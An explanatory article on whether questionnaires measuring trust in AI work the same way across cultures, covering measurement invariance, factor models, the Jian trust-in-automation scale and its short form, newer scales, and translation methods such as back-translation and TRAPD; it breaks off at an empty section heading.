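# Do Questionnaires About Trust in AI Mean the Same Thing Across Cultures?

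## Trust, reliance and what it takes to measure them alike in two populations

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups of people. For a questionnaire about trust, this means that two people with the same level of trust are equally likely to give each answer, whichever country they live in. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have long applied the idea to school tests and social surveys. It matters for artificial intelligence because researchers, companies and governments now compare how much people in different countries trust AI systems, usually with questions written and tested in English.

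Suppose such a survey reports an average of 3.6 out of 5 in one country and 3.2 in another. People in the first country may well trust AI more, but it may also be that the translator picked a stronger word for "trust" in the second, or that people there avoid the top of any five-point scale. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right, so a ministry that reads the gap as a difference in national attitudes is assuming the first one without evidence.

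### What the clerk thinks and what the clerk does

An AI system in a benefits office reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it. A clerk checks each recommendation and can accept or overrule it.

Trust is the clerk's attitude toward the system, a willingness to depend on it without being sure that it is right. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automated machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions hold in the benefits office, since the clerk cannot rework every file and has to answer for the mistakes. The definition that Lee and See found most widely used is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, but they would call that an intention, which comes one step after the attitude.

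The clerk also had a general readiness (or unreadiness) to trust technology before first logging in. Researchers call this propensity to trust, and a single questionnaire can cover both it and trust in one system. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* lists 19 items from a questionnaire by Körber, including "I trust the system", which is about one system, and "Automated systems generally work well", which is about such systems in general. Respondents to a national survey about "AI" have no particular system to judge, so their answers probably come closer to measuring propensity to trust.

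Reliance is behaviour, such as the clerk clicking "accept". Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. The reverse happens in the benefits office when a clerk with forty files left at four o'clock accepts recommendations without much trusting them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also describes people who have little trust in a system but must rely on it.

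People can even trust one source more while relying more on another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on students who thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from teaching staff and from AI. They trusted the staff more because of their credibility, but relied more on the AI because of its social advantages. Interviews of this kind show that this happens but are a poor guide to how common it is.

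Neither quantity measures how well the clerk checks the system's recommendations. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One clerk accepts those 90 and overrules the ten wrong ones. A colleague also accepts 90, but these include all ten wrong ones, and the ten he overrules are right. Both clerks rely on the system 90 percent of the time, but only the first clerk's reliance is perfectly calibrated. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and the colleague does both. After screening 729 search results, they kept only 22 experimental studies with an objective measure of how well people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

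Lee and See use "calibration" to describe trust itself, meaning how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Well-calibrated trust is not enough for calibrated reliance, because a clerk who correctly believes that the system is right nine times in ten may not know which of its answers are wrong.

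### From an attitude to a tick on a form

A researcher infers the clerk's trust from ratings, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), of statements such as "I trust the system's recommendations". Psychometricians call each statement an item. They treat trust as a latent variable, or factor, which is an unobservable quantity that they assume causes the answers.

The usual model is a straight line. Each item has an intercept, which is the answer to expect from someone whose trust is zero. Zero does not mean an absence of trust here. The analyst decides where it lies, and commonly puts it at the average of one of the countries. Each item also has a loading, which is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. Everything else that pushes the answer up or down, from a misread word to a bad morning, goes into the error. So

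answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

or, in the symbols of Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, *y* = *τ* + *λη* + *r*. Invariance has a compact definition in the same terms:

P(*y* | *η*, country) = P(*y* | *η*)

Once an analyst knows a person's trust, learning the person's country adds nothing to the prediction of the answer.

Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, compare measurement invariance to using the same temperature scale in two regions. A Fahrenheit reading is 32 plus 1.8 times the Celsius reading, so relative to Celsius it has an intercept of 32 and a loading of 1.8. We can tell that 95°F in Houston and 35°C in Bangkok are the same temperature because we know the intercept and loading, but we can't look up those values for a translated questionnaire.

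Wu and colleagues distinguish the latent variable, a statistical quantity that an analyst computes from answers, from the construct, the theoretical idea of trust. Invariance concerns the latent variable, so even a perfect result does not show that the items capture what people in either country would recognise as trusting a machine.

### An intercept that differs

Suppose clerks in two countries, A and B, trust the system equally and answer the same item. In both countries, a one-unit increase in trust raises the answer by 0.8, but the intercept is 3.6 in A and 3.2 in B.

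| Clerk's trust | Expected answer in A | Expected answer in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The averages differ by 0.4 even though trust does not differ. An analyst who assumed a common intercept would divide the gap by the loading, 0.4 / 0.8, and report that clerks in A are half a unit more trusting. If the unit is one standard deviation, that would be a respectable effect in survey research. The same mismatch can also hide a real difference. If the clerks in B had trusted the system half a unit more, their average would have been 3.2 + 0.4 = 3.6, the same as in A.

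Single answers mislead in the same way. Ignoring error, trust equals (answer − intercept) / loading, so an answer of 4 implies a trust of 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B. Wu and colleagues give a starker example, an imagined mathematics test with a loading of 1 in both countries and intercepts of 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan. A score of 5 then corresponds to an ability of 3 for an American student and 1 for a Japanese student.

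With a single item, no statistical method can tell a shifted intercept from a difference in trust. More items help because the gap between populations can differ from item to item. If clerks in B score 0.4 lower than clerks in A on this item but the same on five others, the item itself is probably the problem, which psychometricians call item bias. But suppose clerks in B score 0.4 lower on all six items, which have equal loadings, because people in B are reluctant to agree with statements of any sort. Lower trust would produce exactly the same pattern. A test of invariance can therefore fail to detect a habit of answering, known as a response style, if it is uniform enough across items.

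### A loading that differs

Suppose now that the item's intercept is 3.6 in both countries, but its loading stays at 0.8 in A and falls to 0.4 in B. This could happen if the translated word is vaguer, so that trusting and distrusting clerks in B give more similar answers. At a trust of 1, the expected answers are 4.4 in A and 4.0 in B; at −1, they are 2.8 and 3.2. Trusting clerks in B therefore look less trusting than clerks in A with the same level of trust, while distrusting clerks in B look more trusting than their counterparts in A, so no single correction to the averages will fix the item.

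Relations with other variables suffer too. Let trust have a standard deviation of 1 in both countries, let the error have a variance of 0.36 in both, and let the true correlation between trust and reliance (the share of recommendations that a clerk accepts) be 0.5 in both. The correlation that a researcher sees between the item and reliance is the true one multiplied by the loading and divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

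- In A the answers have a variance of 0.8² + 0.36 = 1.00, and the visible correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.00 = 0.40.
- In B the variance is 0.4² + 0.36 = 0.52, whose square root is about 0.72, and the visible correlation is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.72 = 0.28.

The item is a weaker measure in B, but a researcher could easily misread the lower correlation as evidence of a culture in which attitudes govern behaviour less. Unequal error variance alone can have a similar effect. With a loading of 0.8 in both countries and an error variance of 0.96 in B, the observed correlation in B falls to 0.32. Analysts therefore prefer to correlate the factors, from which the model has removed the error, rather than the raw answers.

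Working with factors does not help if the analyst wrongly forces the loadings to be equal. The model then underestimates the spread of trust in B because the answers there are muted. If trust is the predictor, each apparent unit of it contains more than one real unit, so the slope from trust to reliance comes out too steep in B. If trust is the outcome, say of training, the slope comes out too shallow. Guenole and Brown confirmed both biases in a simulation with a six-item scale and 1,000 respondents per group, in which they halved the loadings of up to three items in one group. They also found that serious bias appeared at considerably lower levels of ignored non-invariance than earlier work had suggested.

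### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians arrange the possible equalities as a ladder. Each level keeps the requirements of the one before it and adds another.

| Level | What is equal in every country | What an analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factors | The structure of trust |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Relations between trust and other variables |
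| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average trust |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Pooled observed scores, such as plain sums of answers |

Configural invariance would fail if clerks in one country held a single opinion of a system and its developers, while clerks in another held separate opinions of each. An overall trust score would then correspond to a single attitude only in the first country.

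Metric invariance means that a questionnaire's items have equal loadings in each population, so trust is measured in the same unit. It allows researchers to compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data. In *An English-Language Adaptation of the Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues report that their three-item scale of trust in other people reached metric invariance between the United Kingdom and Germany. They correctly concluded that correlations based on the latent factors are comparable between the two countries. The result does not show whether Britons trust more or less than Germans, because comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

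Comparisons tend to fail at the step from metric to scalar invariance. Wu and colleagues compared mathematics scores from a 1999 international school test across seven countries. All 21 pairs of countries had the same structure and 19 had equal loadings, but only seven also had equal intercepts. All twelve pairs of an English-speaking country and an East Asian one failed the intercept test, as did Australia with the United States and Japan with Taiwan. Given these results for school mathematics, there is little reason to presume that a question about trusting a machine would be more comparable across countries. Researchers have also tended not to test intercepts. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review of invariance studies in applied psychology, which found that 99 percent of the studies tested loadings and 12 percent tested intercepts.

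Intercepts can differ even when country and language stay the same. Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz (2026), in *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes*, compared people who answered the European Social Survey in person with compatriots who answered by video. For three items on trust in other people, loadings were equal across the two modes in all six countries. Intercepts were equal for all three items in four countries. In Estonia they were equal for only some of the items (partial invariance), and in Iceland scalar invariance failed.

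Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Wu and colleagues insist on it because "error" is rarely pure noise. The error term can hide the effect of a poor translation on one item. Their data give this worry little support, since all seven pairs that passed the scalar test also passed the strict one. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, takes the more usual view that scalar invariance is enough for comparing group averages. That conclusion depends on treating the answers as points on a continuous scale.

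Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) conclude in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing groups on plain averages of items with ordered answer categories requires strict invariance. On a five-point item, a respondent who would answer 4.8 on a continuous scale can tick nothing higher than 5. Extra noise will push some such answers down to 4 or 3 but none above 5, so the average drops even though trust hasn't changed. With three or more categories, scalar invariance is still enough to compare factor averages, provided that the model is correct. In one of their simulated data sets, with 1,000 respondents and a real difference between the groups, a test on the plain averages missed the difference and a test on the factor averages found it. This result fits research on trust in AI better than results for continuous scales do, because most questionnaires in the field use a few answer categories and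 most headlines about them report plain averages.

Comparing two individuals is harder still. Sočan proves that two people from different groups with the same sum score can have different expected levels of the trait even under strict invariance. Because a sum score is noisy, the best estimate of a person's trust is adjusted towards their group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on omega, the share of the variation in sum scores that comes from the factor. If omega is 0.8 in both countries and average trust is half a standard deviation higher in B, then a clerk in B has an expected trust level 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 standard deviations higher than a clerk in A with the same score. This difference is small, but it grows as the scale gets shorter and noisier, so an employer who screened clerks in both countries with one cut-off would need to know about it.

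### Why a high alpha in each country is no evidence

Reports on translated scales often offer Cronbach's alpha as reassurance. Alpha is a measure of internal consistency, of how strongly the items of a scale vary together, and many researchers are content with a value above 0.7 or 0.8. The formula, as *Thinking thrice about sum scores* gives it for a scale of *p* items, is

*α* = (*p* / (*p* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

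Cronbach's alpha is calculated only from variances. Subtracting 0.4 from every answer in country B changes no variance, so alpha stays the same. For example, if trust has a variance of 1, four items that each have a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36 give an alpha of 0.88, whether their intercepts are 3.6 or 3.2.

Alpha can also miss loadings that differ between countries. If all four loadings in one country are halved to 0.4 and the error variance is reduced to 0.09, each item's variance falls from 1.00 to 0.25 and the variance of the total falls from 11.68 to 2.92. Both fall in the same proportion, so alpha is still 0.88, even though a given difference in trust now changes an answer half as much in that country as in the other.

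*Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing*, a cross-national study of social attitudes, could not establish full invariance across countries, although its six scales had alphas between 0.68 and 0.83 on the pooled data. The study therefore warns that differences in scores between countries may partly reflect translation, response styles or item bias.

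## Choosing a trust scale and checking it in one population

A researcher comparing benefits clerks in two countries first has to decide what to ask them about, because questionnaires on "trust in AI" measure at least four different things.

| What the scale measures | Sample item | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in one system | "I am confident in the system" | People who have used or watched that system |
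| Propensity to trust | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | Anyone |
| Perceived trustworthiness | "The system is reliable" | People who know something about that system |
| General attitude to AI | "AI will improve my life" | Anyone who has heard of AI |

The last item is typical of general attitude scales such as the four-item AIAS-4.

A person's general propensity to trust machines is a poor substitute for their trust in a particular system, especially one that performs badly. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 people in the United States a short scenario about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the system had performed well and half that it had performed badly. When the system had performed well, propensity correlated with trust in it at 0.67 for the car,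 0.41 for the assistant and 0.53 for the app. When it had performed badly, the correlations were 0.15, 0.13 and −0.09, none distinguishable from zero with about 45 people per group. So clerks in a country where people are readier to trust machines may be no more trusting of a system that keeps making mistakes than clerks elsewhere.

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement of a system's qualities, which people can make without being willing to depend on the system. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues stress this difference in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Their eight-item scale, PT-LLM-8, covers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will" and then names a quality such as accuracy, privacy or fairness, so a respondent could reasonably read it as a question about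 trust. The word "primary" also complicates comparisons between countries, because respondents rate the LLM they use most. If people in two countries mostly use different products, a gap in scores may only reflect differences between the products.

A scale about one named system suits the clerks, who fill it in after using the system for some weeks. A national survey can only measure propensity to trust or general attitude. In either case, an existing scale is usually better than a new one. Kohn et al. (2021) reviewed measures of trust in automation and warn that popular measures may be flawed, and that newcomers to the field write their own and never validate them.

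### Twelve statements made from words

The most widely used scale is the Trust in Automation Scale, developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo in the late 1990s. In *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, researchers there criticized earlier questionnaires for lacking an empirical basis and failing to distinguish trust from distrust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) first described the scale in a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. The journal article that most people cite followed in 2000.

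They started from words that people associate with trust. A cluster analysis, which sorts things by similarity, produced two groups of words, and from these they drew twelve statements. The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", though "I am familiar with the system" does so less clearly, since a clerk can distrust a system because of being familiar with it. In McGrath and colleagues' data, familiarity correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Extremely").

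Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the scale passed six of their 13 checks. They found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the twelve statements before publication, because participants had rated words and Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned those words into statements.

The scale's central assumption is that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one line. Jian and colleagues inferred this from correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between ratings of trust and ratings of distrust. If those were ratings of words, as the reviewers' account implies, the correlations show that words close in meaning to "trust" are far in meaning from "distrust". They don't show that a person who trusts a machine has no distrust of it, since people can have opposite feelings at once, such as love and hate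 for the same person.

The scale may also inflate trust scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original form skews towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the skew is equally strong in two countries, it cancels out when an analyst subtracts one average from the other, but a claim that "most clerks trust the system" would still overstate trust. If the skew differs between languages, it creates a spurious difference between the countries.

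The scale goes by several names, which causes confusion. Researchers call it TIAS, TPA (for "Trust between People and Automation") or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, and Yankouskaya and colleagues list TIAS and TPA as two separate instruments. Körber's later questionnaire is also called Trust in Automation. According to the HRI Scale Database, its final version includes two items that Körber added after the analysis, so the published checks do not cover them. If a survey is described only as using "the Trust in Automation scale", readers may need to look up the items to know which questionnaire it used.

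### One factor or two

Analysts use confirmatory factor analysis to test how many factors lie behind a set of answers. They specify which items belong to which factor, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the variances and covariances in the data. Twelve items have 78 variances and covariances (12 × 13 / 2). A one-factor model has 24 free parameters (a loading and an error variance for each item), which leaves 54 degrees of freedom, or ways the data could contradict the model.

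Two numbers commonly summarise how badly a model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures its improvement over a model in which all the items are unrelated, and by convention should be at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is a measure of misfit per degree of freedom and should be below 0.06. In its basic form it is

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

where χ² grows with the gap between model and data, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of responses.

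In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the Jian scale in a preregistered experiment. They showed 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system". Such edits are common, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that they can easily undo a scale's validation.

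A one-factor model fitted poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted much better, though its RMSEA was still above the cutoff Scharowski and colleagues had adopted. They advise researchers to report separate trust and distrust scores and never to combine them.

McGrath and colleagues gave the opposite advice from similar data. An exploratory analysis of their first study suggested two factors, with "I am wary of the system" loading on both. In a second study, 270 more people read about systems that had or lacked integrity, such as a phone-plan assistant that pushed sponsored plans. A two-factor model again fitted tolerably. They still kept a single total score and judged the scale valid, because the twelve items were highly consistent and the total fell sharply for untrustworthy systems and predicted people's intention to use the systems.

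| | Scharowski and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 US residents | 270 US-based people in each of two studies |
| What each person judged | Two systems on video | One system in a written scenario |
| One-factor model | CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157 | Not reported |
| Two-factor model | CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103 | CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.94 for trust, 0.88 for distrust | 0.94 for all twelve items |
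| Recommended score | Two separate averages | One average |

So the two teams agree about the structure but disagree about whether to use a single score. McGrath and colleagues' main argument for a single score is its alpha of 0.94, which is weak evidence. If the seven trust items and the five distrust items were completely unrelated, but each set was as consistent as Scharowski and colleagues found, alpha for all twelve would still be about 0.84, assuming equal item variances. Most researchers would consider that acceptable. With the correlation of −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found between the two scores, alpha rises to about 0.94, the same figure that McGrath and colleagues take as a sign of one construct. The total score also falls for bad systems, but this doesn't show that it measures one construct, since a sum of two attitudes will fall if both worsen.

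### How reverse-worded items can create a false distrust factor

The data can show two factors even if people hold a single attitude, because the distrust items are also the scale's reverse-worded items, on which a high number means low trust. Some respondents overlook the reversal, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. Both teams concede that wording might explain their results.

Suppose that trust is a single line and that people also differ in their habit of agreeing. Leaving out random error,

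trust item = trust + habit

distrust item = −trust + habit

Before adding the items up, an analyst reverses the distrust answers (2 becomes 6 on a seven-point scale), which turns them into trust − habit. The covariance between two items of the same kind is then the variance of trust plus the variance of the habit. Between a trust item and a reversed distrust item, the covariance is the variance of trust minus the variance of the habit. Items of the same kind therefore correlate more strongly than items of different kinds, and a factor analysis produces two factors.

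Even a weak habit of agreeing would be enough to produce the correlation of −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found. Corrected for measurement error, that correlation is −0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) = −0.77. If trust has a variance of 1 and the habit a variance of 0.13, about an eighth as much, the factors also correlate at −(1 − 0.13) / (1 + 0.13) = −0.77.

Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust relate differently to emotion, as theorists of trust between people have long held, and that the difference goes beyond a change of sign. Positive feelings correlated 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. However, a habit of choosing high numbers would also produce this pattern, because it would push all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker.

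The video results also suggest that trust and distrust are a single attitude. Compared with the good chatbot, the bad one lowered average trust by 2.57 points and raised average distrust by 2.50. For the car, trust fell by 2.04 points and distrust rose by 2.05. Trust and distrust would have to change together like this if they were a single attitude, although two attitudes with different causes could also do so.

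Still, the case for treating distrust as a separate attitude is reasonable. Someone who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it. Someone who uses one daily may trust it to write poems and distrust its scientific references, a combination that Scharowski and colleagues regard as ideal. A total score would put both people near the middle. The study's pooled data may also make trust and distrust look more like opposites than they would in an ordinary survey, because the videos moved the two scores in opposite directions. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the correlation between the scores among people who watched the same video is about −0.46. Clerks who all use one system would be in a similar position to these viewers.

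Better experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could separate wording from content by adding statements such as "The system is not deceptive" and "The system is unreliable". If answers then group by whether a high rating is favourable to the system, the distrust factor is an artefact, and if they group by topic, it is probably real. Researchers could also test whether distrust predicts how often people reject a system's advice after accounting for trust. A simpler step would be to fit both models to McGrath and colleagues' public data. Fit statistics cannot test their suggestion that trust and distrust both stem from one broader factor, because that factor would only have to explain the single correlation between the two, which it can always do.

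### The three-item version

McGrath and colleagues also wanted a scale short enough to use repeatedly during a task. They kept the three items that did best in their first two studies. These items ask how confident respondents are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how much they can trust it. They then tested this short form, the S-TIAS, on the phone-plan assistant with 182 and 180 new participants, about half of whom got the full scale instead.

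The short form separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale did. When performance varied, the difference was 2.1 standard deviations on the short form and 1.6 on the full scale. When integrity varied, it was 1.9 on the short form and 1.8 on the full scale, although none of the short form's three items mentions integrity. Together with the other predictors, the short form explained 85 and 88 percent of the variation in people's intention to use the assistant, against 80 and 76 percent for the full scale.

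Those last figures are less impressive than they look, because McGrath and colleagues had chosen the items partly for their correlation with intention. They also measured intention with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close to asking about trust again, and did not observe whether anyone followed a recommendation.

The S-TIAS has no distrust items, so the dispute over distrust doesn't affect it. It also can't be tested in the same way, because its three items have six variances and covariances and a one-factor model of them has six parameters, so the model will fit almost any data perfectly. The model can fail only if an analyst adds restrictions, such as equal loadings in two countries.

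### Newer scales and the groups behind them

Three newer scales come with fit statistics, each from a single population.

| Scale | Participants in the test | Factors | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-LLM-8 | 376 UK users of LLMs | 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Larasati and colleagues | 300 online workers | 8 | 0.987 | 0.046 |
| Choung and colleagues | 403 US adults | 2 | 0.955 | 0.106 |

Yankouskaya and colleagues recruited 752 frequent or dependent LLM users to study PT-LLM-8, explored the answers of one half and tested a one-factor model on the other. A plain one-factor model of eight items has 20 degrees of freedom, but theirs has 17 because they let the errors of some items correlate. The model's RMSEA of 0.09 is evidence of a real, if modest, misfit. They attribute the high value to chance, based on 2,000 simulated data sets in which their model was true, but the RMSEA lay between about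 0.05 and 0.08 in 95 percent of these.

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, wrote 16 items for laypeople, two for each of eight components of trust, and tested them on workers who had watched videos of health apps. Their scale is the best fit of the three, but some of its components are barely distinct. Perceived reliability and perceived helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so respondents probably didn't hold separate opinions of them. In interviews with nine laypeople, some took "appropriate methods" in one item to mean ethical methods, while others took it to mean effective methods. The final scale still uses the word "appropriate", so a translator would have to choose between these meanings.

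The scale by Choung and colleagues separates "human-like trust", in a system's benevolence and integrity, from "functionality trust", in its competence. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used it with Americans who were about to debate a chatbot. They told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, though the model was the same. Human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the "Chinese" chatbot, while functionality trust did not differ, so a single total score would not have shown which kind of trust had changed.

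Liu and colleagues' two-factor model initially had an RMSEA of 0.106. They noticed that two benevolence items were nearly paraphrases of each other, and when they let the items' errors correlate, the RMSEA fell to 0.076, with a CFI of 0.978. The change is sensible, but they made it after seeing the data, and the overlap may be specific to the English wording. Translation could make those two items less similar or make two others more similar.

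Of these validations, only that of PT-LLM-8 included a formal invariance test. It compared men and women, and the scale passed at all four levels, with the CFI staying between 0.955 and 0.957. Gender is easy to compare because one survey in one language supplies both groups. But this comparison doesn't test for the problems most likely to arise between countries, since British men and women read the same words and grew up with much the same habits of filling in forms. Yankouskaya and colleagues also required participants to identify as British in culture and norms.

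### Why the structure at home matters abroad

To test configural invariance, an analyst needs a factor model that fits well in at least one country. If the model fits badly in the first country, a bad fit in a second could come from differences between the countries, from the translation, or from the original problem with the model.

An artefact that arises within a single population can also look like a cultural difference. Suppose that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension in both countries, but the tendency to agree with statements has a variance of 0.13 in country A and 0.02 in country B. After reversal, the trust and distrust factors would correlate at 0.77 in A and 0.96 in B. An analyst might report that people in A distinguish trust from distrust and people in B do not, even though the two populations differ only in how much this tendency varies from person to person.

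The choice of score then determines how much such a habit distorts the averages. Suppose clerks in both countries trust the system equally, but clerks in B answer every item half a point higher.

| Score | Apparent difference, B minus A |
|---|---|
| Trust (seven items) | +0.50 |
| Distrust (five items) | +0.50 |
| Total of twelve, distrust items reversed | +0.08 |
| S-TIAS (three items) | +0.50 |

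In the total score, the reversed items cancel most of the habit's effect, leaving a difference of (7 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.08. Scharowski and colleagues reject the total on structural grounds, but it is the best protected against this bias, while the short form has no protection. Reporting trust and distrust separately makes the bias easier to notice, because the clerks in B would appear both more trusting and more distrustful than those in A.

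## Translating the scale and collecting comparable answers

The researcher who chose a scale for clerks in country A now needs a version for country B. Cross-cultural psychologists sort the possible faults into construct bias, method bias and item bias (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997, *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*).

Construct bias means that the idea being measured differs between populations. Van de Vijver and Tanzer's example is filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, which involves more duties toward parents in China than in Western countries. Trust in a benefits system could differ similarly. By trust, clerks in A might mean only that the system's recommendations are accurate, while clerks in B also mean that the ministry will not use its records to punish them. A questionnaire about accuracy would then cover all of trust in A but only part of it in B. Van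 de Vijver and Tanzer would limit the comparison here to the shared part and admit that the measure is incomplete in B.

Method bias comes from how a study collects its answers, including who takes part and who hands out the forms. If clerks in A answer anonymously online and clerks in B return their forms to the manager who bought the system, the clerks in B will probably report more trust than they have. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, note that method bias tends to affect scores throughout a questionnaire, which makes it easy to mistake for a real difference.

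Item bias affects single questions. For example, "What is the capital of Poland?" is a poor measure of general geographical knowledge in an international test, because pupils who live near Poland have an advantage. The item "The system provides security" on the Jian scale may have this bias, because Chinese and German each have a common word that covers both safety and security (*ānquán* and *Sicherheit*). A clerk in Berlin may think of accidents where a clerk in London thinks of hackers.

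Van de Vijver and Tanzer stress that bias depends on which groups are being compared. A scale may be biased when used to compare Germans with Japanese but not with Danes, so researchers can't use data from one country to show that a translated scale is free of bias. Since statistical tests can miss faults that shift the answers to every item together, researchers have to prevent those faults before collecting any data.

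### Back-translation and team translation

Most people who adapt a scale translate it closely and keep every item. They could also replace the items that don't work well in country B, or write a new scale for B. A new scale may suit clerks in B better, but its scores can't be compared numerically with those from A, as He and van de Vijver point out.

Researchers traditionally check a close translation with back-translation. One person translates the scale into the new language, another independently translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The method appeals to project leaders who can't read the new language, and it can expose a missing phrase or a lost "not".

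Back-translation is much weaker on shades of meaning. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a test question that asks where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version says "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. But that is the correct Swedish expression, and a competent translator will turn it back into "webbed feet", so comparing the back-translation with the original won't reveal the problem.

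In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr studied the records of a large European survey from 2012. Additional people who compared the back-translations with the originals did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers also checked the translations directly. Compared with their findings, back-translation had raised a number of false alarms and missed many problems.

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, no longer recommend back-translation. They recommend a team procedure called TRAPD, after its five parts:

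- **Translation:** two or more translators each produce a draft independently.
- **Review:** the translators go through the drafts with reviewers who know about questionnaire design and the subject.
- **Adjudication:** someone with the authority to do so settles the remaining disputes and approves a version for testing.
- **Pretesting:** people from the target population try out the questionnaire, and the team revises it.
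- **Documentation:** everyone records their doubts and decisions along the way.

Two drafts make it harder to believe there is only one right translation. Discussing them aloud also helps the team notice words that people write but rarely say. Mohler and colleagues maintain that this process is no more expensive than other approaches.

| Fault in the translation | Back-translation | TRAPD |
|---|---|---|
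| A missing phrase or reversed meaning | Usually exposes it | Usually exposes it |
| Stiff, over-literal wording | Often hides it, because literal wording translates back easily | Reviewers are likely to hear it |
| A correct word that is too strong or too weak | Often hides it | Reviewers may notice it |
| A sentence that respondents understand in an unexpected way | Hides it | Pretesting may reveal it |

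The answer options need to be translated with the same care as the items. Mohler and colleagues describe an analysis of five surveys that asked people in four countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate their health. Inconsistent translations of the option "fair" changed the distribution of answers. On the Jian scale, a milder word for "Extremely" would make people more likely to choose the top option on every item.

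Psychologists who adapt AI scales have been slower than survey methodologists to abandon back-translation. They relied on it for the Chinese version of the Jian scale, two Japanese attitude scales and a recent comparison of China and the United States, all discussed below. The Chinese Jian scale and both Japanese scales also began with two independent translations, as TRAPD does, but none of the papers reported a thorough pretest.

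We have little evidence that TRAPD produces more comparable data. Nießen and colleagues used it for their scale of trust in other people, which reached metric invariance between Britain and Germany. But without a translation of the same scale made by another method, we can't tell whether TRAPD contributed to that result. A direct test would be to translate one questionnaire with TRAPD and with another method, then compare the data, as Behr and Hanke (2019) planned to do.

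### What happened to "wary", "unethically" and "afraid"

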